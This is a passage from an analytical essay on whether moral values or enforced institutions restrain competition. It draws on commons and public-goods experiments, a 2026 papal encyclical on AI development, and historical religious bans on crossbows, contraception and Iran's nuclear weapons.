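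A fine deters violations only if the people who enforce it are honest often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, building was always worth 1 more than restraint, so a fine of 2 deters a company that expects to pay it more than half the time. Suppose the fine depends on an employee who reports the violation, an inspector who investigates, a prosecutor who brings the case and a judge who convicts, and each independently does this 80% of the time. The company then pays only about 41% of the time, so building is still worthwhile. If each does this 90% of the time, the company pays about 66% of the time and the fine deters it.

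Legislators can also make up for unreliable people. A fine of 3 would deter the company even at 80%. If twenty employees know about the violation and each has only a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is still 64%. A well-designed law can therefore work with a few conscientious people in a mostly indifferent workforce, although no fine helps if nobody reports violations or the judge takes bribes. This is consistent with Madison's view in *Federalist* No. 55 that republican government relies on people's better qualities more than any other form does.

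Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan similarly argued for institutions over moral bioenhancement. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator nearby. On this view, people become more generous to strangers when they are safe and prosperous, so it is better to reduce disease, scarcity and conflict than to alter people's brains. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, quote them as saying that institutions can get people to treat foreigners as if they had equal moral worth, even without being able to love or empathise with them.

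Persson and Savulescu reply that in a democracy, voters must first elect politicians who propose such institutions. They say that agreements that could solve climate change and global poverty have been before UN negotiators for decades without winning wide acceptance. They also think the fleas are a poor comparison, since people favour their relatives and the near future even when nothing threatens them. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), they add that people's feelings and behaviour fall well short of official declarations of human rights. Their opponents Buchanan and Powell accept in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that further progress towards a more inclusive morality is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

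Persson and Savulescu are right that somebody has to want the institution, but they probably exaggerate how much virtue that takes. In 2008, Britain's Parliament made an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 legally binding, almost without opposition. A later parliament could repeal that law, and passing a target is easier than meeting it. Still, the best reason to think better institutions are easier to get than better people is that a law needs a majority of legislators on the day of the vote, whereas voluntary restraint may need nearly every company to hold back every day.

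People can also support a law out of self-interest, as when those who live beside a polluting factory want it regulated. The argument that laws depend on moral conviction is therefore most persuasive when the victims are unborn, foreign or not human, as in Jonas's examples. It is weaker for a technology that might kill the voters themselves, provided they believe in the danger early enough.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

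In his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Pope Leo XIV rejects relying on either values or rules alone. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports his warning that AI could deepen inequality, weaken human relationships and concentrate power.

In paragraph 106, Leo writes that invoking ethics in the abstract isn't enough, and that AI requires legal frameworks and oversight. In paragraph 107, he opposes a morality for AI that only a few people set. This gives him a reason to want public rules even if AI developers are sincere. A company could write a thoughtful moral code for its system, follow it, and still have made choices for millions of people who had no say in them.

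Leo then argues in paragraph 110 that regulation alone is also not enough. He says AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from the mentality of armed competition. In paragraph 111, he appeals to the developers.

The game between two companies makes the idea of disarming a mentality fairly precise. Mutual restraint broke down in that game once each company valued a point of lead over its rival at half a point. If they valued it at only a tenth of a point, mutual restraint would be stable again, though each would need to be more than 70% confident that the other would hold back, compared with 50% if neither cared about the lead. A less warlike attitude could therefore make restraint considerably easier, even if the companies still cared somewhat about being ahead. They would still need to trust each other, and the change in attitude wouldn't help if the prize were so large that a company wanted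 it for its own sake.

Chris Olah said at the presentation that his own lab is among those under these pressures. *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026) lists geopolitics and pride alongside money and ambition. Because he thinks these incentives will always influence even sincere people, Olah asked for informed outside critics who would tell the labs when they were failing.

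Outsiders can judge a lab more freely than its employees can, but they usually know less about its work and can't order it to stop. To have much effect, they must persuade its staff, its customers or a government. Olah hoped that governments, among others, would push events in a better direction, but he didn't propose a specific law. He also said that nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains of AI with poor countries, and he called on the Church not to let the world ignore the problem. The Church can keep raising it, but someone would still have to collect and distribute the money.

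The encyclical's appeal to developers faces Fauchet's objection that companies with stricter standards fall behind. Hardin's worry also applies, because if the developers whom Leo persuades resign, only those he failed to persuade will remain. Leo also asked for laws, but a law on AI would have to cover countries where few people recognise his authority. His call to disarm is also hard to turn into a treaty, because inspectors can count warheads but have no comparable way to check whether a government has given up a mentality. A state that distrusts its rivals would want to see limits on something measurable, such as the computing power they use to train AI systems, before it changed its own attitude.

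## What do experiments show about values under competition?

Hobbes thought unenforced promises were only words. Economists have tested this by letting people promise each other to hold back, then giving each a private chance to cheat for money. Other researchers have tested whether markets, belief in gods, and fines change what people are willing to do.

### Promises without enforcement

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) built a laboratory version of Hardin's pasture. In each round, players divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more into it. Players who looked after only themselves would overuse the resource. The researchers let some groups talk, others pay a fee to fine a fellow player, and others do both.

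*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarises results from commons experiments. When each player had 10 tokens a round and could neither talk nor fine anyone, groups earned 37% of the possible maximum. When players could sit together and talk before each round, groups earned close to 100%, even though players made their decisions anonymously. They broke their agreements on 19 of 368 occasions, or about 5%.

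With 25 tokens each, players had more to gain by cheating, and words alone worked less well:

| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of maximum earned, before fees and fines |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine one another | 39% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Agree on a plan and set their own fines | 93% |

When players could fine each other but not talk, the fees and fines used up the whole gain. Some fined players took revenge on the most cooperative members, whom they suspected of fining them. Groups that talked once and then used fines kept 69% after paying for them, only slightly more than the 62% earned by groups that talked before every round.

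The 93% comes from four groups that chose to adopt their own system of fines. Two other groups chose not to, earned 56% and broke their agreements 42% of the time. The comparison may overstate the effect of the fines, since groups that can agree on a penalty are probably more cooperative to begin with.

Hobbes was therefore wrong about these players, but they did face an informal sanction for breaking their promises. Players could see when the group had exceeded its agreed total, but not who was responsible. They scolded the unknown cheat anyway (one used the word "scumbucket"), and cheats often went back to the agreed level afterwards. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment, also involving Ostrom, in which players moved figures around a screen to harvest a shared resource. Talking again helped more than penalties.

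Players who were given 25 tokens and allowed to talk still broke their agreements 13% of the time. If five laboratories each broke a promise at that rate, independently of one another, the chance that all five would keep it would be about 50%.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) studied punishment in a simpler game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and can keep them or contribute them to a common project. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gets back 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44, so the game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

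When players could not punish one another, contributions to the group fell to very low levels. When they could see what others had contributed and pay to reduce those players' earnings, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of what players had. Players spent money punishing free riders even when they would not meet them again, so any benefit would go to somebody else's future group. This supports the idea that people will give something up to uphold a norm, as neighbours do when they shun someone.

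But free riders in this game couldn't retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players punish back, contributions fell steadily, about as fast as they did without any punishment. Companies and states can usually hit back at a rival that penalises them, so Nikiforakis's version is probably closer to their situation.

### Do markets wear values down?

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers bought and cared for those that participants saved. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone let the mouse die for €10 or less. When a seller with a mouse bargained with one buyer over how to split €20, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a market of seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did.

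A sizeable minority refused throughout. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page that quotes the paper, reports that 22.2% of traders in pairs and 24.1% in the larger market never traded. Among people who decided alone and could name a price, 27.1% turned down even €50. About a quarter of participants therefore seem to have had a moral commitment in the strict sense, at least at these prices. But their refusals may have saved few mice in the larger market. If each of the seven buyers wanted one mouse, two of the nine sellers could refuse without changing how many died.

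Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that Falk and Szech had compared people who made one decision alone with traders who had ten rounds, and had classified each seller by the lowest price he or she accepted in any round. Bartling and colleagues separated the effect of trading from the effect of repeated choice. Their participants, students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs, enough to pay for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

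| Share willing to accept 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was held constant, although comparing only the 41.2% with the 74.5% reproduces Falk and Szech's result. Each figure comes from only about 100 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

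Participants didn't become steadily more selfish over the ten rounds. Among those who decided without bargaining, about 60% changed their price at least once. Of these, 89% would take 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42% would in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treated a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another.

This is reassuring about markets but discouraging about conscience. When a technology can't be taken back, one lapse is enough to defeat restraint, because a company that refuses to build it nine times can still build it on the tenth.

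These bargaining experiments also left out an important part of competitive pressure. Either bargainer could save the mouse or pay for the operation by refusing, whereas a company that refuses to build something often expects a rival to build it instead. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Bartling and Özdemir tested whether people excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it. Participants didn't use this excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the act. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if they expected somebody else to do so in their place. A norm might therefore keep people from using the excuse, but many new technologies arrive before people have agreed on a norm.

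In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of how competition itself affects moral behavior. They invited research teams to design online experiments, randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs, and ran the 45 that the teams delivered on 18,123 people. In one experiment, participants were paid for each puzzle they reported solving, so they could cheat. Those in the competitive version also earned a bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another experiment, the fastest worker in a group of 25 won £10, and then participants decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

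Across the 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than one who hadn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Even this small effect is somewhat uncertain. It didn't show up clearly in the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest, and it shrank to 0.066 after an adjustment for four designs in which noticeably more people dropped out of one version than the other.

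The effect also varied a lot between designs. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two that it made them behave better, and the other 36 were inconclusive. The spread that Huber and colleagues estimated implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. In 26 of the designs, behaving badly helped people win, as it would in a race to build a dangerous technology. The effect wasn't clearly larger in those designs, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

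Competing for a few pounds, then, does little to corrupt the average person. But Hardin worried that conscientious people would be displaced by others, and Huber and colleagues couldn't have observed this because they still counted participants who behaved well and lost.

### Does religion add anything?

Informal sanctions fail when nobody is watching, but belief in a god who sees everything might still restrain people. In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Shariff and Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences, some of which contained words such as "divine" and "sacred". Each participant then divided ten dollars with an anonymous stranger. In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, those who had seen the religious words gave an average of $4.22, and the others gave an average of $1.84.

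A second experiment, with 75 people, added sentences with words such as "police" and "jury", which had almost the same effect as the religious ones. Even if the results were sound, they would not show that reminders of God work better than reminders of the law.

The results probably weren't sound. Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated the first experiment with about 650 people, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found no effect. In *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018), Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough again found that hidden religious words didn't make people more generous, even religious people. Openly asking people to think about religion did have a small effect on believers. A more favourable 2016 review by Shariff and colleagues found that religious reminders affected believers but didn't reliably affect anyone else.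 So the best case for religion here is modest and depends on people already believing.

Better evidence comes from comparing people who hold different beliefs about their gods. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) had 591 people from eight communities, in places including Fiji, Siberia and Tanzania, play a game. Each player had 30 coins and two cups. The money in one cup went to a distant stranger of the same religion, and the money in the other went to the player or to someone from the player's own community. For every coin, the player silently chose a cup and rolled a die, which decided whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so players could cheat without being caught.

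An honest player would put about 15 coins in each cup. People who said their god knew more about human conduct and punished more of it gave more coins to the distant stranger. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang et al., 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people. Those who believed in a watchful, punishing god favoured their own community less and shared more with distant people of the same religion. Their treatment of people of other religions varied from place to place.

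The researchers couldn't randomly assign religious belief, so something else about the believers may explain their honesty. If the belief does cause it, religion could support restraint where inspectors and neighbours can't see. The effect might be weaker between rivals of different faiths. The players also followed a rule whose fairness nobody disputed, whereas many developers sincerely think that building their technology is right.

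### Can a fine weaken conscience?

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the best-known evidence that penalties can backfire. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child they collected at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16, and stayed high, at about 19 a week, after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. At the four centres without a fine, late pick-ups fell from 10 a week to about 9 and then 8.

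The popular explanation is that parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Economists call it crowding out when a payment or penalty replaces a moral motive instead of adding to it. The effect could outlast the fine if parents kept thinking of lateness as something with a price.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve conscience. The parents' contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. After the fine was introduced, they could infer that $3 was the worst they could expect. Lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as it would if parents were testing how much the centres would tolerate. If this explanation is right, the fine removed a fear rather than a moral commitment, but we can't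 tell from the data which explanation is right.

Other evidence suggests that the result depends heavily on the kind of fine. Online respondents who considered a written version of the day-care story were less willing to be late when there was a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but a real case points the same way. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell by roughly 40%, from about 159 a month to 96.

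The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features. They compared one year with the next in a single town, so something else may have contributed, and the comparison can't show which feature mattered most. Still, the case shows that a fine needn't work like a price.

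The economist Samuel Bowles reviewed 41 experiments in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008) and concluded that incentives often weaken moral motives. His later review of 50 experiments, with Sandra Polania-Reyes, found that incentives sometimes strengthen these motives, but less often. These reviews can't show how often ordinary laws backfire, because researchers tend to design such experiments to test cases where they suspect a problem.

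Deschamps and Pénin mention a case from the early 1990s in which Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the researchers added an offer of compensation. Some residents may have seen acceptance as a civic duty until someone offered to pay for it, or they may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous.

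Penalties can also weaken people's assurance that others will cooperate. Mulder and colleagues, cited by Deschamps and Pénin, found that introducing sanctions could reduce cooperation in groups whose members had trusted one another highly, apparently because members took the sanctions as a sign that others were less cooperative than they had seemed. Rawls argued the opposite, that penalties remove the grounds for suspicion. Both effects are plausible, and Rawls's is more likely to dominate where rivals already distrust each other, since they have little trust to lose.

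### From small games to companies and states

Not all of this evidence comes from students, who made up 39% of the participants in Huber and colleagues' experiments. Lang and colleagues included foragers, herders and wage labourers. The low stakes are a more serious weakness than the use of students. Ostrom's players cheated more when they could gain more, which suggests that promises would be much harder to keep when breaking them could earn billions of dollars.

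But a larger temptation doesn't always make people less honest. Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. In the three countries where they tried the largest sum, staff contacted the owner about 46% of the time if the wallet held no money, 61% if it held about $13, and 72% if it held about $94. Staff may have felt that keeping more money would make them more of a thief. However, no rival would have gained from their honesty, and $94 is small compared with the profits from a new technology.

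Most of these participants also decided as individuals, whereas companies and states are groups. Wildschut and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally compete harder against each other than individuals do in games where cooperation would benefit both sides. They attribute this to greater fear and greed, two of the motives Hobbes described. This supports Niebuhr's view of groups, though the groups studied were mostly small and temporary, without shareholders, lawyers or a founder's principles.

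An experiment in which people play for a few dollars can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that nobody keeps an unenforced promise, but it can't show how often a government would keep one for twenty years while its leaders, its rivals and the reward for breaking it all changed. Researchers also can't offer participants a lasting advantage over everyone else, which is the reward that might tempt a company or state most.

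## Have religious bans kept technologies out of use?

In the experiments on religion, people who believed in a watchful, punishing god were more honest when small sums of money were at stake. Religious authorities have sometimes asked people to give up much more. In 1139 a Church council told soldiers to stop using bows against fellow Christians, although archers helped win battles. In 1968 a pope told couples not to use contraceptives, which would have helped them plan their families. From the early 2000s, Iran's Supreme Leader said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons, although Iran had nuclear-armed enemies.

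### Archers and crossbowmen

Nearly a thousand prelates attended the Second Lateran Council, which Pope Innocent II called in 1139. Canon 29 of the council forbade slingers and archers to use their "deadly and God-detested art" against "Christians and Catholics", according to the translation in Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*. Other translators write "crossbowmen" instead of "slingers".

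The penalty was anathema, a solemn expulsion from the Church. Under canon 3, anyone who knowingly dealt with an excommunicated person incurred the same penalty. On paper, this gave people a reason to shun an offender even when doing so hurt them, because refusing would hurt them more.

The ban covered only shooting at Christians. A king could still train archers and buy crossbows for a crusade, and he would have both when he next fought a Christian neighbour.

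Historians disagree about what the council meant. H. J. Schroeder, the priest who made this translation, thought canon 29 referred to a kind of tournament in which people shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager. But the council had already condemned tournaments in canon 14, with a different penalty, and "against Christians" would be an odd phrase for a shooting contest. The historian Matthew Strickland treats the canon as an extension of the Peace and Truce of God, the Church's campaign to limit fighting among Christians (*War and Chivalry*, quoted in a forum thread started by Semaphore, 2018). His reading seems more likely, since canons 11 and 12 belong to the same campaign.

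The ban failed whether it applied to tournaments or to war. Schroeder says that tournaments grew more popular despite harsher measures in 1215 and 1245, and disappeared only in the mid-sixteenth century. Strickland writes that missile weapons were so effective in war that commanders ignored the canon completely. Archers and crossbowmen remained an essential part of English royal armies, and both Richard I of England and Philip Augustus of France used crossbowmen in large numbers. In 1215 the English barons made King John promise in Magna Carta to send his foreign crossbowmen out of the country, so he had evidently not reserved them for wars against non-Christians.

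Marek, in the 2023 article *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, also concludes that the Church's ban on bows and crossbows had little effect on medieval armies. According to Marek, theologians and Church lawyers held that the ban didn't apply in a just war. Rulers seldom think their own wars unjust, so almost any ruler could claim this exception. Marek thinks the ban's main purpose was to limit war itself, and that the choice of weapon stopped mattering once a war counted as just.

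The council also made little provision for enforcing canon 29, which has no procedure like the one in canon 12, on the truce. Canon 12 required bishops to warn an offender three times, excommunicate him and notify neighbouring bishops in writing, and bishops who disobeyed risked losing their rank.

Conrad III of Germany is supposed to have been the exception. In "Unilateral Disarmament: 1139 A.D.", a 1961 article in *The Nation*, Jack Rothman wrote that Conrad kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years while trying to persuade other rulers to do the same. A modern encyclopedia of military history also says that Conrad condemned the weapon in his lands. The forum thread traces the claim to these two works, but neither passage it quotes cites a medieval source. Conrad died in February 1152, about thirteen years after the council, so somebody may have assumed that he obeyed for the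 rest of his reign. The canon also covered ordinary bows, which the story doesn't mention. Without a supporting chronicle or charter, the story shouldn't count as evidence that a ruler obeyed.

### *Humanae Vitae* and contraception

Pope Paul VI issued the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* in July 1968, eight years after American regulators approved the contraceptive pill. He ruled out anything a couple did before, during or after sex to prevent conception, though he allowed couples to avoid conception by limiting sex to infertile days. Most of the commission advising him had wanted to relax the Church's existing ban, and newspapers had published their report the year before, so many Catholics expected him to agree.

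Many Catholics were already disobeying the Church's ban on artificial contraception when the 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae* reaffirmed it. *The Revolution in Birth Control Practices of U.S. Roman Catholics* (Westoff and Bumpass, 1973) draws on national surveys of married women. In 1965, about half of Catholic wives were using methods the Church disapproved of, and by 1970 about two thirds were. The change was greatest among women who took communion at least once a month. The encyclical may have slowed the trend, but it didn't reverse it.

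By the 2000s, Catholics and other Americans differed little in their use of contraception. Jones and Dreweke (2011), in *Countering Conventional Wisdom*, analysed a US government survey from 2006 to 2008. Among women who had ever had sex, 98% of Catholics had used a contraceptive method other than natural family planning (timing sex to avoid fertile days), compared with 99% of all women. The widely quoted 98% figure overstates disobedience, because a woman who used a condom once at nineteen counts the same as one who has taken the pill for a decade.

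Figures on current use are more informative. Among sexually active women who didn't want to become pregnant, 68% of Catholics relied on sterilisation, hormones or an intrauterine device, compared with 73% of mainline Protestants and 74% of evangelicals. Only 2% of the Catholics relied on natural family planning, and the figure was no higher among those who attended church at least monthly. Some of the women left out because they were trying to conceive may have been following Catholic teaching by welcoming a large family, but even a generous allowance for them wouldn't make obedience common.

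The Pew Research Center found in 2016 that 8% of American Catholics thought using contraceptives was morally wrong, and only 13% of those who went to Mass every week did. In 2024 it found that 83% of American Catholics wanted the Church to allow contraception. Most of them therefore seem to have lost the moral commitment or never had it, rather than to be breaking it under temptation.

Competitive pressure can't explain why Catholics used the pill despite the Church's ban. A couple who obeyed the pope didn't fall behind couples who disobeyed, and didn't need assurance that anyone else would obey. The benefits of contraception were private, immediate and large, and most of the burden of going without it would fall on the couple themselves. Hardin's herdsmen had reason to worry about ruining their pasture, whereas Catholics who used the pill could see no victim and had only the Church's word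 that they were doing wrong.

Nobody else could see whether a Catholic couple used banned contraception. A neighbour might notice that a family had only two children, but the parents could have used the permitted method of abstaining on fertile days, or had trouble conceiving. A priest would normally find out only if the couple told him in confession. Some bishops also left the decision partly to the couple. In September 1968, Canada's bishops said that Catholics who sincerely tried to follow the teaching but couldn't could in good conscience choose what seemed right to them.

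The ban has worked better where the Church can see what people do and controls their jobs. Catholic hospitals in the United States follow directives from the bishops and generally refuse to sterilise patients for contraception. A surgeon can't easily perform that operation without the hospital noticing. Many patients can go to another hospital, but the policy still limits use of the procedure.

Paul VI appealed to governments as well as to conscience, asking them not to tolerate laws that would bring forbidden practices into family life. Ireland had already banned the sale and import of contraceptives in 1935. In 1971 a group of Irish women took a train to Belfast, bought contraceptives and openly carried them back through customs in Dublin. Parliament began to relax the law in 1979. The law had made contraceptives harder to get for more than forty years, a greater effect than the teaching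 had by itself elsewhere, but it didn't last once enough people stopped believing in it.

### What Khamenei forbade

In the early 2000s, Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader from 1989, began to speak of a religious ban on nuclear weapons. Canon 29 could work only if thousands of commanders obeyed it, and *Humanae Vitae* only if hundreds of millions of Catholics did. But Khamenei had the final say over Iran's nuclear programme, so his own belief might have been enough to make his ban work.

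It is surprisingly hard to establish what he ruled. A commentary in The National in March 2026 pointed out that no clear text of the fatwa was ever publicly available. Khamenei and his officials described it in different ways over the years:

| Source | What it described as forbidden |
|---|---|
| Iran's statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), August 2005 | Producing, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons |
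| Khamenei's message to a disarmament conference, April 2010 | Using them |
| Khamenei's speech to nuclear scientists, February 2012 | Possessing them |
| Summary on Khamenei's website | Building and using them |

In 2021 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, told senior clerics that nobody could stop Iran from building a bomb if it decided to, but that "we have not decided to do so based on our Islamic thinking". His explanation sounds more like a policy with a religious reason than a permanent prohibition.

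Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that Khamenei had banned only the use of weapons of mass destruction, and that Iran falsely presented this to the world as a ban on having the bomb at all. The 2010 message fits that claim, but the other three descriptions don't. Isfahani works for an Iranian opposition group and wants the United States to destroy the regime, so he has an obvious reason to choose the narrowest wording. But because the ruling has no agreed text, anyone can easily choose the wording they prefer.

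### A fatwa and a governmental decree

A fatwa is a qualified jurist's opinion about what Islamic law requires. In Shia Islam, the majority faith in Iran, ordinary believers choose a senior jurist and follow his rulings, so followers of different jurists may live by different rulings. A jurist can change his mind when he learns more or the facts change. Most Shia jurists say a believer choosing a jurist should pick a living one, although those whose jurist has died can often continue to follow him.

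A governmental decree is an order from the ruling jurist as head of state. It binds everybody in the country, including jurists who disagree with him, and he can issue or withdraw it for the good of the state. Ayatollah Khomeini, the republic's founder, wrote to then-president Khamenei in January 1988 that the Islamic state could suspend even prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca if its interests required it.

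As both a jurist and head of state, Khamenei could have issued his ruling against nuclear weapons as either a fatwa or a decree. Officials usually called it a fatwa, and nobody has produced a published decree in the same terms. A decree would have bound more people while he lived, but on Khomeini's view, Khamenei or a successor could have set aside either one by declaring that the state's survival required a bomb.

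### How negotiators used it

In August 2005, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, held an emergency meeting after Iran restarted nuclear work it had suspended. Iran formally cited the religious ruling at the meeting, and the ruling became a central part of its public position (Goldberg 2026, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*).

Western leaders sometimes found the fatwa useful too. In September 2013, President Barack Obama suggested at the United Nations that it could help form the basis of an agreement. The fatwa let Iran's leaders accept limits without seeming to surrender, since they could say they were only promising what their religion already required.

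The negotiators didn't trust the fatwa, however. Their 2015 deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% for fifteen years, limited its stockpile to 300 kilograms and gave inspectors more access. The usefulness of these terms didn't depend on whether the fatwa was sincere.

### The treaty, and enrichment to 60%

Iran already had a legal duty not to build a bomb. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons, so it may not make or acquire them and must accept inspections. One test of whether values worked alone is that the actor faced no legal penalty for going ahead, and Iran's restraint fails that test.

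Iran's record is also evidence against a long-standing religious objection to nuclear weapons. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated set of activities relevant to designing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some of them afterwards, all under Khamenei's leadership. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 mainly because of international pressure. An opposition group had exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and the United States had just invaded neighbouring Iraq over alleged weapons of mass destruction. A government with no religious objection might also have stopped that year under such pressure.

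The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope for each atom of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That ratio falls to less than one at 60% enrichment and to about one ninth at the 90% typical of weapons. Iran had therefore done well over nine tenths of the separation work needed for weapons-grade uranium by the time it reached 60%.

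By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. No other country without nuclear weapons was making it. Iran had not violated any wording of the fatwa, but it had eliminated most of the time it would need to build a bomb.

Iran still had not built a nuclear weapon by March 2025, when the US Director of National Intelligence told Congress that her agencies believed it was not building one and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

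### After Khamenei's death

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, they struck Khamenei's compound in Tehran and killed him. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks* reported that nobody had seen Mojtaba in public since he was injured in the February attack, and that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had never met him.

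The argument over the bomb grew much more open that autumn. In October the lawmaker Ahmad Naderi called for Iran to get a nuclear weapon and predicted that Mojtaba's fatwa "will be different", according to International Business Times' *Iranian Lawmaker Calls For Obtaining a Nuclear Weapon* (2026). On 30 October, a Tehran prayer leader called a revised nuclear doctrine "a national demand" and urged officials to send the leader a proposal. Isfahani notes that this cleric chairs the council that scripts such sermons, so he was probably not speaking only for himself.

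The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes growing pressure for nuclear weapons from clerics as well as politicians. Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said leaders were discussing the matter but had made no new decision. President Masoud Pezeshkian and former president Hassan Rouhani still supported a peaceful programme.

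In an interview published on 21 November, Araghchi said that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it. Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026) adds that Iranian officials were still citing Khamenei's fatwa and that Mojtaba had issued no decree overturning it. On 22 November, Brigadier General Mohammad Jafar Asadi said that religious rulings on making nuclear bombs may change with circumstances. Goldberg reports that Asadi stressed that he was not a qualified jurist and that only jurists could decide.

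Araghchi went further on 7 December, when he told the American commentator Tucker Carlson that the fatwa no longer existed (Hindustan Times, *'No fatwa anymore'*, 2026). According to Sputnik Brasil's *Irã não tem mais decreto religioso que proíba armas nucleares, afirma chanceler* (2026), he said that the United States had ended it by killing Khamenei.

Araghchi is a diplomat, so by Asadi's account he had no authority to say whether the ruling still binds. The National explains that religious rulings can outlive the cleric who issued them, but their authority depends on his successors reaffirming them. Mojtaba could let this one lapse by never mentioning it. The statement was also useful in negotiations, because Americans who believe the religious barrier is gone have more reason to want a deal. Press TV's *War, sanctions, talks* (2026) reports that in the same interview Araghchi pointed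 to the 2015 agreement as proof that diplomacy could keep the programme peaceful.

His two interviews don't necessarily contradict each other. In November he discussed state policy, and in December a religious ruling, and Iran can keep the policy after losing the ruling. But if it does, that would suggest the policy had other support all along. The opposition of Russia and China is one obvious possibility.

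### Restraint, cover or a cost of reversal

Iran's state media present the ruling as sincere. Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026) traces it to Quranic principles of justice and calls it proof that religious reasoning can guide nations. The best evidence for sincerity is that Khamenei didn't publicly withdraw the ban in the eight months after the bombing of June 2025, when many Iranians thought a bomb would have protected them. However, the attack had wrecked his enrichment plants, and trying to build a weapon might have provoked another attack sooner. Iran's weapons work before 2003 also shows that he either came to his conviction late or had been willing to ignore it.

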